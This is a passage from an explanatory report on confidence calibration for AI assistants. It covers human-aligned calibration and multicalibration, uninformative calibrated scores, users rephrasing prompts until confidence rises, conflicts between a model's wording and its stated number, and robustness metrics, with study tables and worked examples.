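### When the user also has an opinion

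Users often have their own idea of whether an answer is right. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study how people combine their own confidence with a classifier's. They assume that a rational person's trust never falls when one of these confidences rises and the other stays the same. They prove that calibrated confidence can make it impossible for such a person to follow the best policy.

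The table adapts the smallest example in their proof, with invented accuracies. The six filled cells are equally common, and each shows how often the model's answer is correct.

| User's own confidence in the answer | Stated confidence 0.70 | Stated confidence 0.75 | Stated confidence 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | – | – |
| Medium | 60% | 90% | – |
| High | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to its heading. The user's confidence is also informative, with accuracy rising from 60% to 75% to 80% down the rows. With a threshold of 0.65, the best policy is to accept only the answers in the 90% cells. At a stated confidence of 0.75, the user would have to accept when moderately confident and refuse when highly confident. Nobody would sensibly adopt that rule without a record of many past cases. The best policy gains 2.5 minutes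 per answer, compared with 2.33 for the best policy in which trust never falls.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property *alignment*. Confidence is aligned to within α if, apart from a small exempt share of cases, accuracy never drops by more than α when the model's confidence and the user's own both rise or stay the same. Some policy in which the user's trust never falls as these confidences rise is then nearly optimal. With the times used here, it loses at most 26.5 × α minutes per answer, or about half a minute for α = 0.02.

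Multicalibration achieves alignment if the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence. Suppose accuracy is within α/2 of the stated confidence at every level in every group. Take two cases in which the user's confidence rises from h to h′ and the stated confidence from b to b′. Then

accuracy at (h, b) ≤ b + α/2 ≤ b′ + α/2 ≤ accuracy at (h′, b′) + α.

In the table, multicalibration would replace every number with 0.60 or 0.90, and the user would only need to compare it with 0.65.

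The study covered 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four yes-or-no tasks. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's. The percentages show how often a positive case received higher confidence than a negative one.

| Task | Largest alignment error | Classifier alone | Person alone | Person with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City in a photo | 1.3 points | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
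| Period of a painting | 5.8 points | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm in a text | 22.4 points | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Income above $50,000 | 29.8 points | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People using the classifier beat the classifier alone only on the task with the best alignment, and by just 0.3 points. The other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst on the income task, yet people nearly matched the classifier there, while they fell 4.7 points short of it on the paintings task. The tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution. The data do support their assumption about behavior, because participants raised their confidence more when the classifier's confidence was higher.

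In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within a single task. They recruited 703 people for a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a random card from the pile was red, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's confidence. In three of the four conditions, the AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers changed its alignment by skewing which cards the players saw. Of these three, the worst-aligned condition had the lowest measured ECE, so an ordinary calibration check would have favored it.

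The fourth condition used the same skewed cards as the worst-aligned condition, but multicalibrated the AI's confidence to players' own confidence, using data from other players. This cut the largest alignment error from 20 points to 12, and players chose the likelier color about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their initial guess had been the better one and weak when it had not. In conditions that were better aligned without multicalibration, the gain after poor initial guesses was at least 15 points, but those players also saw different cards, so the 2-point gain is the fairer estimate of multicalibration's effect.

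Alignment could also help people learn from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment, the best policy is a threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's own confidence. Someone who knows this needs to learn only a few thresholds rather than a separate decision for every pair of confidences. On data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that assumed such thresholds learned faster on all of them except the income task. The experiments tested algorithms rather than people, and the algorithms were given the correct outcome after every decision, which chat users often aren't.

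A chat system also usually has no measure of the user's confidence. It could prompt the user for one before showing its own, or group users by how sure they claim to be, as SyRoUP does. Whether the user proposes an answer is only a rough substitute for this measure, because one person may propose a guess and another a near certainty. Multicalibration over behavior groups therefore does not guarantee alignment.

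### Calibrated but uninformative confidence

A model can be calibrated by group just by stating each group's average accuracy. In the running example, it would state 0.60 for all 400 answers that follow a proposal. A user who checks every answer below 0.65 would then check all 400, including the 240 that are correct. A score that gave 0.90 to 200 of these answers and 0.30 to the other 200, with matching accuracies, would be just as well calibrated, but the user could accept the first 200 without checking them and save 1,000 minutes.

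The usual measure of ranking can also overstate how much a score reveals about the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026). One confidence score depended only on the question's difficulty. Its ECE was 0.01, and it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 83% of the time. But it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence, so it couldn't help a user choose between them.

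Real methods can have similar faults. On SciQ, a score computed from the models' attention patterns had the lowest ECE (0.02) of the ten methods Xia and colleagues tested. But it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Whether a score is informative enough also depends on the decision. Hullman describes two equally calibrated predictors, each perfect on one aspect of the outcome and ignorant of the other. A user who needs to know about only one aspect will find one predictor ideal and the other useless.

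### Rephrasing until the number rises

A user who wants reassurance may reword a question until the model's confidence is high enough. The number they accept is then the highest of several, which tends to be too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*. Calibration doesn't prevent it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, but choosing the option with the best prediction still leads to a large overestimate.

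Suppose half the questions a system answers are easy and half are hard, and it gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It states a confidence of 0.75 for three quarters of the easy answers and one quarter of the hard ones, and 0.45 for the rest. Both confidence levels are calibrated. The answers given at 0.75, for instance, are correct with probability 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75.

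Now suppose each rewording produces a new confidence score for the same answer, and users try up to five wordings, stopping when they see 0.75. They see 0.75 for nearly all the easy answers, but also for 76% of the hard ones. Only 64% of the answers they accept are correct, which is below the threshold of 0.65, so on average they would do better to check.

A behavior group can account for repeated attempts if the system remembers them. In the example, when a confidence of 0.75 follows four of 0.45, the answer is correct 32% of the time, and a calibrator with a group for this pattern would output 0.32. This doesn't work if the user starts a new conversation for each attempt.

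Users can also protect themselves by choosing an answer and evaluating it in separate steps. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, study a similar bias in systems that sample many answers and use the most common answer's share as its confidence. They choose the answer from one batch of samples and measure its share in another, which removes the upward bias. A user could likewise settle on an answer, ask once more in a fresh conversation and rely only on the new number. In the example, answers that get a confidence of 0.75 on this extra attempt are correct 78% of the time.

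### When the wording and the number differ

The model may write "The capital is definitely Lyon" while a separate calibrator assigns that answer a 40% probability of being correct. Such large differences are plausible because separate measures of confidence in the same answer often disagree. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that models' verbalized confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities.

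Confident wording can make readers less careful. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written moral judgment with its reasoning. They added an error to some of the reasoning and varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement and trust on scales from 1 to 7.

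| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made participants report fewer errors but hardly changed their agreement or trust. Asking users whether they trust a system would therefore miss the effect. From the figures, the averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which participants also found hardest to notice.

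Park and colleagues did not show a numerical confidence, so it remains unclear how readers respond when the text sounds sure and the number is low. Readers do take some notice of an AI's certainty, since participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were slightly more confident in their own decisions when that certainty was high. But warnings do not reliably improve decisions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people received AI advice with a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words or an indirectly stated answer. Each measure reduced overreliance in some settings, but the measures generally did not help people rely on the advice only when it was right.

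If an operator has the model rewrite its answer to fit the calibrated number, the new wording will convey that number imprecisely. According to *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), people translate expressions of confidence into numbers differently depending on context and expertise. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models' expressions of confidence generally lacked clearly distinct meanings. Removing words such as "definitely" from low-confidence answers is probably safer than trying to express 60% in prose.

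### Should confidence stay the same when the wording changes?

Xia and colleagues argue that good confidence needs three properties besides calibration:

- *Robustness*: the same answer gets the same confidence when the prompt has different wording but the same meaning.
- *Stability*: differently worded answers with the same meaning get the same confidence.
- *Sensitivity*: answers with different meanings get different confidence.

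They measure robustness and stability as 1 minus the typical spread of the scores, so 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is how much more the scores differ between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. They tested ten methods on 11 models and four sets of questions, with ten wordings of the instructions and ten sampled answers per question. The table shows some of the averages on SciQ.

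| Source of the confidence | ECE | Ranking | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 68% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Token probability with Platt scaling | 0.10 | 68% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 73% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15 | 64% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 | 68% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
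| Probe that reads the end of the answer | 0.15 | 75% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Most methods were robust and stable but not sensitive. Stability alone means little, since the probe that takes only the question as input is stable because its confidence can't depend on the answer.

Sensitivity is useful for finding scores that ignore the answer, but it is not a good target by itself. Platt scaling moved the scores closer together, which cut sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 without changing the ranking. In the simulation, a score that was random for each answer reached a sensitivity of 0.18, as high as P(True) here, although its stability was only 0.72. Different answers also should not always get different confidence, because two wrong answers can be equally implausible.

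Robustness can conflict with group-wise calibration. Xia and colleagues varied instructions that were nearly interchangeable, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", so a change in confidence between them is probably noise. But if a wording lowers accuracy, calibrated confidence should fall too. Suppose that, in the running example, a calibrator knows only whether the user proposed an answer, and the model answers "Paris" either way. Group-wise calibration gives that answer a confidence of 0.767 without a proposal and 0.60 with one. If half the prompts contained a proposal, robustness would be only about 0.92. Keeping both confidences at 0.70 would make robustness perfect, but would again mislead the user whose threshold is 0.65.

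Robustness and calibration within each group conflict less as the calibrator gets better at judging the answer itself. A user's proposal lowers accuracy by making the model give wrong answers more often. If the calibrator gives the wrong answer "Lyon" low confidence and the right answer "Paris" high confidence however the user words the question, average confidence falls after proposals because the model answers "Lyon" more often. Confidence can then be both robust and calibrated in each group.

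Until a calibrator can do this, an operator can use labeled answers to check whether accuracy differs between wordings at the same stated confidence. If it does, the confidence for each wording should match its accuracy. If it doesn't, the operator can average the raw scores over several rewordings and recalibrate the result, which also leaves users less noise to exploit by rephrasing.
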